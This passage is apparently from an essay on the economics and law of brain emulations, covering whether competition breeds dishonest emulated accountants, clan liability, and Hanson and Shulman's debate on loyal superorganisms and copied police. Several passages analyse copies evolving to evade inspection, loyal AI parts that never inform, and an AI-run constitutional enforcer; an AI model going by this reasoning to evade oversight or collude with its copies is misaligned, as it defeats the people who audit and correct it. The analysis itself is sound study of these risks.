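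One of the teams offers a possible reason for the small average effect. In The Conversation (2023), it reports that people who lost the competition in its experiment became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners did not change. Nobody had yet repeated the finding. If it holds, competition could increase dishonesty among emulations more than the average suggests, because when one clan wins most of the work in a trade, the trade consists mainly of losers for as long as they can afford to run.

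These experiments involved small sums and anonymous strangers online. They are reassuring mainly about human character, since they show that an hour of rivalry does not turn most people into cheats. The experiments cannot measure selection, because no participant could be copied. Even if competition never changed any accountant's behaviour, it could still change which accountants were copied.

### What makes honest work pay

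The garages and the large firms differ in who can observe a violation and who suffers from it. These differences also determine whether an honest accountant is copied more often than a dishonest one.

Judging workers by measurable output favours honesty only if the measure is hard to fake. The apprentices who skipped checks were rewarded for the number of files they closed, but they would have been penalised if an independent reviewer had counted their errors. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the cars ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared emissions outside the laboratory with the official standards and found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

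Emulation could make some hidden qualities easier to check. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed system in which copies of two parties can examine private information and which releases only a single yes or no. A client could send a copy into the safe to review everything its accountant had done, including confidential work for others, and report only whether it was satisfied. This would take about an hour of labour, which might be worthwhile for a large account but hardly for a routine tax return.

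Repeat dealing gives the accountant something to lose. An accountant who cares only about money will cheat a client if

extra gain per file > chance of discovery × profit expected from the client's future files

Suppose a client will bring 50 more files, the accountant makes a profit of $5 on each, and skipping a check saves $1. The client's future business is worth $250, so skipping the check pays only if the chance of discovery is below 0.4 per cent. If competition cuts the profit to 50 cents a file, the future business is worth $25, and skipping the check pays if the chance is below 4 per cent. Competition makes it easier for a cheated client to leave, but it also reduces how much the accountant loses if the client does. If wages exactly equalled the cost of hardware, an accountant would have no profit to lose, although it might still value its own continued existence or that of its clan.

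The discovery also has to come in time. *The Problem of Business Evil* (Thanassoulis, 2025) models people who learn that something they have started is harmful and must decide whether to hide it. The unethical ones can sell their future earnings for more because they delay the market's discovery of what the business is worth. Ethical ones are more likely to lose races to innovate, even though they make society better off. A clan that raised money on its accountants' record could similarly have millions of copies at work before anyone found the first false entry.

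All of this assumes the client wants honest work. A client who wants a false entry keeps hiring the accountant who supplies it, and a reputation for doing so attracts similar clients. Legal penalties could cancel that advantage, and so could changing who hires the accountant. If the bank that relies on the accounts made the choice, an accountant who refused to move January's sales would keep the work, and stronger competition would favour strictness.

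## Enforcing the law when offenders can be copied

When the client wants the false entry, any penalty for making it has to come from outside the bargain, usually from the state. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gives the standard economic account of how such penalties work. People break the law, he assumes, when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For an offender who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, this comes down to one condition. The law deters an offence if

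chance of detection × penalty > gain

Detection here includes conviction, and the offender keeps the gain either way.

Becker also asks whether a government should catch more offenders or punish them harder. Catching them takes police, judges and juries, while raising a fine costs the public almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them severely. He thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. But a penalty can take only what the offender has to lose, which is almost nothing for a short-lived copy but can be a great deal for a clan.

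### What a one-day copy has to lose

Most employers discipline workers by threatening to dismiss them. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explain when the threat works. In their model, a worker chooses between working properly and shirking, and a firm fires anyone it catches shirking. Workers behave if

chance of being caught × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ effort saved by shirking

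If a dismissed worker could immediately get an equally good job, the bracket would be zero and everybody would shirk. Firms therefore pay more than they would need to just to fill the post. When all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes workers fear dismissal. This complicates the forecast of subsistence wages, because an employer who can't easily monitor its emulations may prefer to pay them more, even when others would do the job for less.

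The threat weakens when workers expect to leave soon anyway. In the model, the extra pay that keeps them honest is roughly

effort saved × (rate of leaving ÷ rate of detection)

Suppose bending a rule is worth 5 per cent of a day's pay and the firm has a 1 per cent chance each day of catching it. An accountant who expects to stay for 1,000 days needs a pay premium of only 0.5 per cent to make following the rule worthwhile. A copy that will end after one day needs five extra days' pay for that day, which no competitive firm would offer.

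The law has the same difficulty. Suppose, for example, that a copy's wages exceed its running costs by 2 per cent of a day's pay, and that the law can take only this margin from it. Suppose also that the copy cares only about money and can pass its gain to its clan or a friend before anyone catches it. If the clan has a million copies and loses 30 days of contracts after a conviction, it loses its margin on 30 million days of work, which equals 600,000 days' pay.

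| Who bends the rule, and who pays | Gain (days' pay) | Loss if caught (days' pay) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy; that copy pays | 0.05 | 0.02 | Even certainty is not enough |
| One copy; the clan pays | 0.05 | 600,000 | 1 in 12 million |
| All million copies; the clan pays | 50,000 | 600,000 | 8.3 per cent |

The figures are illustrative, and the last one is sensitive to the gap between wages and running costs. If wages were 4 per cent above running costs, the clan would have twice as much to lose, so a 4 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

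The 8.3 per cent is the chance that the whole scheme is discovered. If investigators could find each false entry independently, a chance of about one in 11 million per entry would deter the clan, because there are a million entries to find. If the entries are all discovered together or not at all, the chance per entry has to be the full 8.3 per cent. That is a realistic danger with copies, because they are likely to think of the same trick, and an auditor's software will either detect it every time or miss it every time.

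Speed also weakens a fixed penalty. If a million copies each gain 5 per cent of a day's pay every day, their total gains will equal the penalty after 12 days. After that, the scheme would not lose money even if detection were certain. At a thousand times human speed, 12 days take 17 minutes. To deter a scheme that lasts longer than this, the law would have to confiscate the gains or make the penalty grow with them.

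Shapiro and Stiglitz mention another possible remedy, a performance bond, money that a worker forfeits if caught. With a 1 per cent chance of detection, the one-day copy would need a bond of five days' pay. To cover a million copies, the clan would have to set aside its entire margin for 250 days. Whoever received the forfeited bonds would also profit from false accusations.

These calculations leave out conscience. *Battle for Our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2023), a legal study of misconduct in organisations, argues that people usually decide by quick intuition and want to think of themselves as ethical. The law therefore also works by expressing society's condemnation, and a scrupulous copy with nothing to lose might obey it for that reason. But the study finds that self-interest tends to win unless the law is prominent in people's minds when they choose. Shared responsibility makes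 people less likely to have the law in mind, and time pressure can do the same. A copy with one hour to complete one step of a tax return would face both.

### Making the clan pay

Hanson expects clans to be legally liable for their members, and the table shows why a government might want this. The nearest human precedent is the criminal liability of companies. Arlen and Kornhauser explain that under United States federal law, a company can be criminally liable for any crime an employee commits in the course of the job, if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. Many other countries hold the company liable only if senior managers were involved or the company had no effective system for preventing crime. The distinction between senior and junior staff would be hard to apply to a clan, because if a clerk and a director are copies of the same person, the clerk's willingness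 to falsify an entry is evidence about the director's willingness to do the same.

Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that deterrence needs penalties for both the individual and the company. The company must not expect to profit from the crime, and it must be better off reporting an offender than keeping quiet. Clan liability could easily fail the second test. Suppose a clan finds one false entry that outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering. If it reports the entry, it loses 30 days of contracts, but if it keeps quiet, its expected loss is three days. To make reporting the better choice, the law would have to cut the penalty for a confession to less than three days.

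Suspending the clan for 30 days would leave a million clients without an accountant, and a court might not dare to do it if the clan did most of a country's accounting. A fine of 600,000 days' pay would deter as much as the suspension, if the clan could pay. Becker points out that a fine only transfers money from the offender to the public, whereas most other punishments also harm people who did nothing wrong.

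The moral objection is that when one copy offends, 999,999 others are punished for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses when such punishment could work. The paper is about AI agents, but it uses the example of human twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose the authorities blame Anna whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and hand Betty her property before a court can seize it. Punishing both twins is then the only way to deter them. The paper concludes that the law should treat agents as one when they share the same goals and as separate when they do not.

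Arbel and colleagues cite a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not distinguish between identical twins and neither would admit to being the father, so the court ordered both to pay child support. Courts would be far more tempted to punish copies jointly if there were a million of them, but would often have less excuse, because copies that start with the same goals may later develop different ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a short statement of the same argument, warns that when the law treats agents with different goals as one, the wrong agent suffers and the wrongdoer is never deterred. For example, a copy who worked as an accountant and left the clan's business fifty subjective years ago may have no influence over it and no interest in its profits. Punishing that copy for the business's offenses would be unjust and would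 deter nobody.

A clan could also try to limit what it has to lose. Arbel and colleagues note that people who fear liability hide behind layers of companies, and that starting another AI agent is far easier than forming a company. A clan might put each risky job in a separate company that owns almost nothing and closes the same evening, which would put the law back in the situation described in the first row of the table. To prevent this, Arbel and colleagues propose a special kind of corporation run by AI agents. It would have a registered human owner and its own property, and it would digitally sign each of its acts so that they could be traced back to it. The cost of registering and funding each corporation would discourage agents from creating thousands of them. For emulations, much would depend on how much capital the law required, since tracing a false entry to the company that signed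 it does little for a victim if the company has no money.

### Hanson's tools for catching offenders

Emulation would also give investigators new methods. In *Rules*, Hanson suggests that a court could run a copy of the accused saved just before the offence to find out what the accused knew and intended. If the accountant says that the December entry was an honest mistake, the court could ask a copy saved at most five minutes earlier whether it knew the sale took place in January.

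A court could question a stored copy as often as it liked, which would make false confessions easy to collect. If an innocent accountant falsely confesses in 1 per cent of interrogations, a prosecutor who runs 1,000 of them will get about ten confessions and might show the jury only those. A fair procedure would require the prosecutor to disclose every interrogation and the court to decide whether the stored copy is a witness or a defendant with a right to silence. The evidence can also hide guilt, because a clan could plan the fraud with one copy and carry it out with another that believes the entry is correct. The second copy's saved state would then show no intent to defraud.

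Hanson also suggests testing an emulation for unconscious bias by splitting it into short-lived copies. A court could give two copies of the accountant the same file under different clients' names and see whether both query the same invoice. This is more reliable than asking about intentions, but it shows only how the accountant tends to act. A tendency to favour rich clients does not prove that any particular entry was false.

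The most original of his tools is a police copy that examines private records in isolation and then ends. If it finds no violation, that is all outsiders learn. Under clan liability, very few such inspections would be needed. Suppose 1,000 of the million accountants falsify an entry each day. Together they gain 50 days' pay, so a one-in-12,000 daily chance of detection is enough to deter the clan. A single police copy that inspects one randomly chosen accountant each day already has a one-in-1,000 chance of catching an offender, provided it can recognise the fraud. Inspectors' skill would therefore matter much more than their number.

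More inspections would mainly add false accusations. If police copies wrongly report a violation once in 10,000 inspections, inspecting every accountant daily would produce 100 false accusations a day, each of which could lose the clan a month's contracts. Inspecting only one accountant a day would produce a false accusation about once every 27 years of the accountants' time.

The design protects secrets better than it protects liberty. A police copy that never reveals a client's affairs can still report whatever the government has made illegal, including criticism of the government. Citizens would also have to trust that the copy was isolated and that it ended. They would have to trust whoever supplied the police too, which is harder if all the police come from one clan.

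Hanson expects surveillance to be more widespread, including tiny physical tags that identify property. Surveillance makes it easier to notice an offence and to tell which of a million identical suspects committed it. It also lowers the cost of catching offenders, which in Becker's analysis is what keeps governments from catching more of them. Privacy is a stronger objection to surveillance than to police copies, because recordings persist and whoever controls them can search them later for other purposes. A recording of one clan member also reveals a good deal about all the others.

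Hanson thinks an efficient legal system might also use less prison and more blackmail. If blackmail were legal, anyone who discovered a fraud could demand money to keep it secret, which would give private individuals a reason to look for frauds and offenders a reason to fear being caught. But if the offender paid, the bank that relied on the false accounts would never learn about them, and a client who found a false entry could keep taking money from its accountant instead of reporting it.

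Hanson sees a danger in judging emulations by what is known about their clan. Courts today often exclude hearsay and statistical generalisations about the groups people belong to, and he interprets these rules partly as a way to keep coalition politics out of legal decisions. He thinks emulated courts may need stronger protections, because clans may form coalitions even more effectively than families do. But if 900 of 1,000 fellow copies had falsified the same file, that would be excellent evidence against the next one. A court that admitted such evidence would convict more of the guilty, but it would also give rival clans a way to attack all of a clan's members at once.

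### Does a copy answer for its original?

People were already discussing this question in 1997, when *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, a post to an internet mailing list, asked what the police should do if a man murders his wife and then duplicates himself before they arrive. If they may arrest only the original, the writer argues, criminals will rush to duplicate themselves. Anders Sandberg (1997), who later modelled moral enhancement, replied with a science fiction story about an amoeba-like alien that escapes punishment by dividing into two halves, which both claim to be innocent and point out that they are under age.

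Whether a copy should be punished for a crime depends on when its state was saved. Suppose the accountant saves its state at nine o'clock, falsifies an entry at ten and is copied at eleven. The eleven o'clock copy remembers committing the fraud and has the motives that led to it. If the law excused this copy, any offender could escape punishment by copying itself and ending the original. A copy started from the nine o'clock state has not committed the fraud, although it would probably do so in the same situation. A court has no grounds to punish it, but a regulator might reasonably forbid firms to use that saved state for accounting, much as it would recall a car with faulty brakes.

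Arbel and colleagues reach a similar view from John Locke's theory that personal identity depends on how mental states are connected, not on the body. They need only a practical version, which identifies a group of agents by whether they act as if they were pursuing the same goals. On that test, the eleven o'clock copy would be liable for as long as it shared the offender's aims. But the test is about deterrence, and it gives a strange result if the copy sincerely repents. With new goals, the copy would count as a different agent and escape liability for a fraud it clearly remembers committing.

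Copies can also divide an offence among themselves. The Institute for Law & AI discusses a legal test based on whether a human who had performed all of an AI agent's actions would have broken the law, and warns that judges may struggle to apply it to agents that copy themselves and delegate to the copies. Suppose one copy of the accountant changes the date on an invoice, thinking it is correcting a typing error, a second books the sale, and a third signs the accounts. A human who did all three would know that the accounts were false, but perhaps none of the copies does. In that case, a court may find no guilty mind if it treats the copies as three people. Treating them as one person would mean attributing to that person knowledge that none of the copies had.

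The standard of care would also change. Hanson points out that the "reasonable person" to whom courts compare a defendant would probably be an emulation. Courts don't expect a human accountant to spend a thousand hours on one file in an afternoon, but they might find an emulated accountant negligent for not doing so if it could have put a thousand copies to work on the file.

### Stolen accountants

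Punishing a clan for its copies' acts requires knowing which copies belong to the clan. But a thief who obtains an emulation's saved state can run a copy in secret, outside the control of both the clan and the law. According to Hanson, most emulations would fear this mind-theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments, and it would provoke great moral outrage.

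He also argues that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. In the worked example, a thief who pays for hardware to run a stolen accountant gains only the 2 per cent margin, while one who also steals the computing time keeps the whole wage, about fifty times as much. This helps to explain why Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, emphasise property rights in computing time. They argue that emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can enforce those rights, but is more likely to destabilise international politics if computing time is easy to steal.

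Eckersley and Sandberg take a similar view of whether to publish emulation methods and software. They think publishing should make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be made secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour publishing because they see some arguments that security is achievable. They are more confident that emulation would be safer if it arrived while processors are slow, because its effects would then be more gradual.

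Clan liability would add a motive for theft unrelated to wages. A rival could steal one copy of the accountant and have it falsify a client's books. The clan would then lose 30 days of contracts, some of which might go to the rival. Digital signatures would help an honest clan disown the stolen copy, unless the thief had also taken a signing key. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, any act with a valid signature counts as the corporation's own, so the clan could be liable for the thief's fraud.

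IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, a commentary on the risks to uploaded people, endorses strong encryption, a device that reports a copy's location, and a function that lets a stolen copy erase itself. The erase function would hinder the police, since a copy that can erase itself when stolen can also do so when they arrive with a warrant.

### Selecting against rule-benders, or for better hiding

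Enforcement can change a workforce even when it deters nobody. A one-day copy may be indifferent to punishment, but if a conviction stops firms from using the saved state it came from, there will be no more copies like it. By the selection equation, what matters is whether this happens often enough to outweigh the profit from bending rules. If rule-benders would otherwise grow 1 per cent faster per round than honest accountants, and detection removes every copy from the offending saved state, their growth relative to honest accountants is

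1.01 × (1 − chance of detection per round)

With a 0.5 per cent chance of detection, dishonest accountants still increase in number relative to honest ones. Their relative numbers start to fall when the chance reaches just under 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, they halve about every 68 rounds.

The calculation assumes that all rule-benders are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of accountants are careless rule-benders with a 2 per cent chance of detection per round, and one in 10,000 is a careful rule-bender with a 0.2 per cent chance. Hiding takes effort, so the careful ones have an advantage of 0.7 per cent per round instead of 1 per cent. After 460 rounds, the careless have almost disappeared, the careful have become ten times as common, and convictions per round have fallen by 98 per cent. A government would probably consider this a success, but the number of careful rule-benders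 is still growing by about 0.5 per cent per round, and after some 1,850 rounds they make up half the profession. With weekly rounds at a thousand times human speed, that takes 13 days.

Harsher penalties cannot prevent this if detection already removes every copy. The authorities have to find at least 0.7 per cent of the careful rule-benders per round, so they need methods that these accountants did not evolve to evade. They could change the methods often and keep some secret. Lenient treatment for clans that report their own members would also help, because a clan can see much more of what its copies do than an outside inspector.

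## Loyalty to one's own copies against loyalty to the law

A clan can see more of what its copies do than any inspector can, but it may use that knowledge to protect them. Carl Shulman argues that competition would fill the economy with superorganisms, groups of copies so loyal that members accept deletion whenever it serves the group. In a talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared their members to social insects and to the cells of a body. Hanson expects copies to trust one another but doubts that their loyalty would go so far or extend over such large groups.

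### How superorganisms could come to dominate

Shulman argues that deletion lets a firm replace tired accountants with rested ones and discard failed experiments on copies. An accountant who cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion, while a member of a superorganism would accept it. Some improvements work only on the mind they were discovered on, so a group that keeps experimenting on one mind could build up a lead that its rivals can't copy.

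Regular deletion also keeps the motives of a superorganism's members the same, which lets them cooperate without courts. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion developing an accountant that works twice as fast. If the new accountants copy themselves freely, their wages soon fall to the cost of hardware and the laboratory never recovers its money. Patents might help, but labour would be a far larger share of business costs than software is now, so the incentive to pirate the accountant would be enormous. The members of a superorganism would refrain from making too many copies, which a competition authority would call a cartel if they were separate firms.

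Low wages then let a group with a small advantage dominate. Suppose hardware for one accountant rents for $100 a day and an ordinary accountant earns $110. If the superorganism's accountants get 20 per cent more done on the same hardware, they earn $132 and can pay up to that much in rent. Once their bidding pushes the rent above $110, ordinary accountants can't afford to run.

Shulman thinks competition between states would defeat a government's ban on superorganisms. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One bans superorganisms and doubles its output every four weeks, while the other allows them and doubles its output every three. After a year, the second economy is 20 times as large. Other governments might drop their bans to keep up, or the leading country might impose its own values on them, by force if necessary.

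Shulman gives the example of a war between two such powers. Each could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own survival would have a strong reason not to attack, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90 per cent of its members is no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day, because it can replace them as it builds new hardware with the spoils of war. If the surviving tenth doubled every three weeks, the population would return to its old size in ten weeks.

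The example assumes that enough factories survive to build the hardware. Hanson expects emulations to fear the destruction that war causes even if they do not fear death. By the same reasoning, a court that deleted 900,000 of a clan's million accountants would barely punish a superorganism that could restart them all the next day. To deter it, the court would have to confiscate its hardware or stop it from using the saved state.

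### Why a copy would agree to be deleted

Shulman describes two main reasons why someone might accept deletion. The first is a view of personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, and that being the same individual does not matter in itself. Someone who agrees may see being deleted and replaced with a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening.

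Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman points out that the survey asked only about a person's future self. A copy facing deletion would have to feel the same way about other copies that are already running.

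The other reason is devotion to a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on with her life's projects. An accountant who regards the other copies as itself has a motive to hide their frauds, whereas one devoted to a cause might hide or report them depending on the cause, which for a few people might be the law itself.

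Emulations could also have ordinary reasons to strengthen such loyalty. Suppose an accountant, A, is about to be replaced by two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B can gain $1 by doing something that costs C $3, a selfish B will do it, leaving the two copies $2 worse off together. A therefore has a reason to make B and C care equally about each other before they start, even if A cares nothing for the copies that already exist. Shulman thinks emulations could find ways to do this by experimenting on copies, as they would to improve skills.

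### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog. He disputes that a large group can easily keep its values the same, and that it would gain much by doing so. He does not dispute that copies would accept being ended. In *The Age of Em*, he expects emulations to regard a short-lived copy that ends as "a part of them they choose not to remember".

Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that a group could install in every member with almost no effort. He doubts that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. For example, a copy that spends years negotiating with clients may come to see honesty differently from one that spends years checking invoices.

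A group could prevent this by running only brief copies of one central mind, but it would then lose much of what its members learned. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge back into one mind. The single mind that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

Hanson also points to the history of species and human organisations, in which winning systems have often enforced strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and teammates share them more closely than citizens of a nation do. Long genetic and cultural evolution has already adapted human minds well to loyal teams, so he infers that making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

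Finally, Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of Shulman's gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough, and land could move to those who used it better without any shared loyalty. Emulations could go further, because they could agree to the terms of a life before it began. A copy would start with certain resources, on the understanding that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. This would select for people who accept such deals peacefully, but he thinks it would take much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would.

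Shared values might stop copies from stealing from one another, but they would still need property rights to protect them from other clans. Once a legal system exists for that purpose, applying it within the clan too takes little extra effort. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown, at most, that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than those we have now.

### Where the disagreement lies

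Much depends on how much output a group loses by using similar minds for different jobs. Suppose the best accountant, programmer and negotiator each produce 100 units a day in their own trades, while the best all-rounder produces 85 in any of them. A superorganism of all-rounders would need to gain about 18 per cent from mutual trust to match a firm of specialists. If the all-rounder produced 98, a gain of about 2 per cent would be enough. Nobody knows which figure is closer for emulated minds. Hanson's historical pattern is only a rough guide, because no species or nation has been able to restore its members from a saved state.

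They also disagree about how much shared values would help. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI systems with the same values could avoid nearly all the costs of people in a firm wanting different things, including monitoring staff and bargaining with people who hide information. Wei Dai expects emulated superorganisms to stay smaller than AI ones, because assigning each job to the emulation best at it brings in minds with different values.

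Hanson answers that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Wei Dai asked him what else gets in the way and received no answer. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting below the post, suggests one possibility from experience of large companies. Staff often agree with the company's aims, but its plan is too big and complicated for any one of them to understand. In the same way, a million devoted accountants could still duplicate one another's work.

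The third question is whether courts work where the gains from cooperation are largest. In a country with good courts, Hanson's contracts seem sufficient for most purposes. A landlord can stop an accountant whose lease has expired even if the accountant no longer agrees, although an unwilling one could spend its last hour selling secrets. No comparable authority exists between hostile states, and a court can do little about a pirate in a country that refuses to cooperate. Shulman's argument is stronger in these cases, and Hanson's appeal to property and contract answers Shulman's war example least well.

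The two forecasts differ less about a single trade than they seem to. Hanson accepts that all the workers doing some range of tasks may be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that these copies would find it easier to agree on values. The million accountants are such a group, so both writers would expect them to be unusually loyal to one another, even if Hanson is right that no superorganism will run the whole economy.

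### Selection for loyalty without selection for lawfulness

A loyal group can keep perfect discipline among its members and still break the law in its dealings with everyone else. To see how selection affects the two traits, treat each clan as a unit that grows at its own rate:

growth per round = 1 + gain from internal trust + gain from breaking the law − expected penalty

Suppose internal trust is worth 5 per cent a round and breaking the law is worth 1 per cent. The expected penalty is 0.2 per cent where enforcement is weak and 2 per cent where it is strong.

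| Clan | Growth, weak enforcement | Growth, strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal, keeps the law | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Loyal, keeps the law | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| Loyal, breaks the law | 1.058 | 1.040 |

After 100 rounds, the loyal, law-abiding clans have grown about 130 times as much as the disloyal ones, whether enforcement is weak or strong. The law-breaking clans have roughly doubled relative to the loyal clans that keep the law if enforcement is weak, and have fallen by about 60 per cent relative to them if it is strong. Loyalty therefore spreads in both cases, but law-breaking spreads only when enforcement is weak. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever trust is valuable and doesn't depend on how the clan treats outsiders.

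Loyalty would also make law-breaking safer. Suppose a fraud would earn $10 million, carries a penalty of $50 million, and needs 100 people to keep quiet. It pays on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in five. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of informing the authorities, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent, and the fraud loses money on average. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one informs is at most 1 per cent, and the fraud pays. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted below Wei Dai's post, Nick Bostrom similarly argues that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees whom anyone could bribe to inform.

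Larger conspiracies need much greater loyalty. If each of a million copied accountants independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of informing, about a hundred would inform. A clan-wide fraud would be safe only if the copies were almost perfectly loyal, which frequently restarting them from a tested saved state might achieve.

The same discipline would make a clan easier to govern if the law punished it as a whole. Its leaders would need convincing only once that fraud was not worth the punishment. They could then rely on every member to stop, with a certainty that the managers of a million human accountants could never have.

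### What human clans suggest

Research on human families supports the idea that loyalty to a group can weaken fairness towards outsiders. In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), Enke measured how tightly extended families bound people together in 1,311 pre-industrial ethnic groups, using signs such as local clans and couples living with their parents, and compared the morals of these groups and of their descendants today. People from groups with tight kinship favoured their own group more and relied on shame, revenge and communal values such as loyalty, while those from groups with looser kinship relied more on guilt, moral rules that apply to everyone, and punishing people who had wronged a stranger. The pattern also held within countries.

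Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues found something similar in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), using measures that included cousin marriage. Of 34 correlations between kinship and psychological traits, 33 went in the direction they had predicted, and 29 were statistically significant. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a news release about the study, reports that diplomats in New York from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get parking tickets and less likely to pay them.

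These are correlations, and Schulz and colleagues warn that their cause is hard to prove without a decisive natural experiment. They also attribute the differences largely to the norms people grow up with. A clan copied from a scrupulous Danish accountant would start with Danish attitudes to strangers, because the accountant would already have grown up with them. Its members might still become less fair to outsiders over subjective centuries, as they came to depend on the clan for work, credit and legal protection.

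Drawing on similar research, Hanson argues in *Beware Extended Family* that strong families tend to make their members happier and healthier but harm everyone else by weakening trust, fairness and the rule of law. He quotes the economist Arnold Kling's summary of a book on clan societies, according to which clans inevitably rule where there is no strong central state. If so, agreements between clans would mainly govern an emulated economy with weak courts, and "law-abiding" would come to mean obeying one's own clan's rules.

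### Nepotism and coalitions

Hanson expects clans to cause more nepotism than families do now. A manager may well choose a fellow copy over a slightly better accountant from another clan. Hanson thinks emulations would need strong policies against this, and would rely less on professional experts because nepotism makes their advice less trustworthy. For example, an auditor from the same clan as the accountant has a reason to overlook an improper entry. A firm could require the auditor to come from another clan, but in a trade with only two good clans, that auditor would belong to the accountant's main competitor and might be biased against the accountant.

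In *Cooperate or specialize*, Hanson argues that firms and cities would have good reasons to limit the power of clans. An industrial economy needs people to change jobs, move house and deal fairly with strangers. Industrial societies therefore gave up many of the benefits of strong families, and he expects emulations to make a similar choice. Firms that depended too heavily on one clan would suffer from favouritism and put people in jobs that did not suit them.

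This is also selection, but it acts on firms and cities instead of clans, and it favours fair dealing between clans. Enke's data fit the idea. Tight kinship had almost no relation to development before industrialisation, when he measured development by population density, but the relation became strongly negative after the Industrial Revolution began. The evidence from individual firms is mixed. Hanson quotes a study of 124 management changes in Canadian family firms, which found that share prices fell by 3.2 per cent when a family member took over and did not fall significantly when anyone else did. Another study he quotes found that firms controlled by their founding families were worth more and ran more efficiently.

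Whether a firm can control its clans also depends on who makes its decisions. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many firms and cities, at a high cost in lobbying and repeated policy changes. Coalitions would shift because a clan left out of one can offer a member a better deal. If three clans divide $300 by majority vote, for example, A and B might agree to take $150 each. C can then offer B $200 and keep $100. A, who now gets nothing, can offer C $150, and so on without end. Larger clans could also create voters by making more copies, which is one reason Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by emulations' running speed is more feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring.

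A coalition that stayed together could do more lasting harm. *Family control and the rent seeking society*, a study of powerful business families, argues that a small elite whose members trust and cooperate with one another gets more out of political rent seeking (using political influence to obtain wealth at other people's expense). A coalition of accounting clans might persuade a government to legalise the December entry, or to require every company to hire three accountants. The public would then be worse off even though the clans obeyed the law.

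### Police copied from a trusted state

Shulman also describes how loyal copies could uphold the law. A government could choose one saved state whose motives it trusted and copy it billions of times to staff its police, army and civil service. A fresh copy would replace each officer after a short period of work, so their views would never drift. There could be one officer for every other resident. Such a force could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction and enforce limits on the copying of emulations. At least within one country, it could therefore stop the competition that, in Shulman's argument, produces superorganisms.

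Watching everyone constantly would take half of all computing power if each officer ran at the same speed as the resident it watched. Deterring a clan from ordinary fraud takes far fewer inspections when the whole clan is liable, so constant watching would make sense mainly for crimes so destructive that even one would be intolerable.

Shulman proposes that hostile states monitor treaties with joint teams of inspectors copied from a trusted mind on each side. The inspectors would run inside a program with public code that protected them from tampering. All would see the same information, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to contain hidden codes. Regular restarts would erase what they had learned, so a state could admit them without giving its military secrets to the other side.

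Using two lineages is the best feature of this design, because copies of one mind share its blind spots. If each lineage overlooks one violation in 20, independently of the other, a joint team misses one in 400. Since the two sides distrust each other, neither is likely to help the other hide a violation. But either could raise false alarms, so an alarm should lead to a joint investigation before anyone retaliates.

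Shulman thinks such arrangements could grow to unite many superorganisms in what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to solve the world's most serious coordination problems. *What is a Singleton?* includes among these problems arms races and a race to colonise space that would burn up shared resources. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar institution run by AI. Its founders would give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the system in several places and reload the original later as a check.

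A force like this would defend whatever its founders had chosen. Shulman says it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, so a dictator has to worry about which units will obey. Officers copied from one saved state would nearly all refuse or nearly all fire, and the dictator could find out which in advance by testing a few copies.

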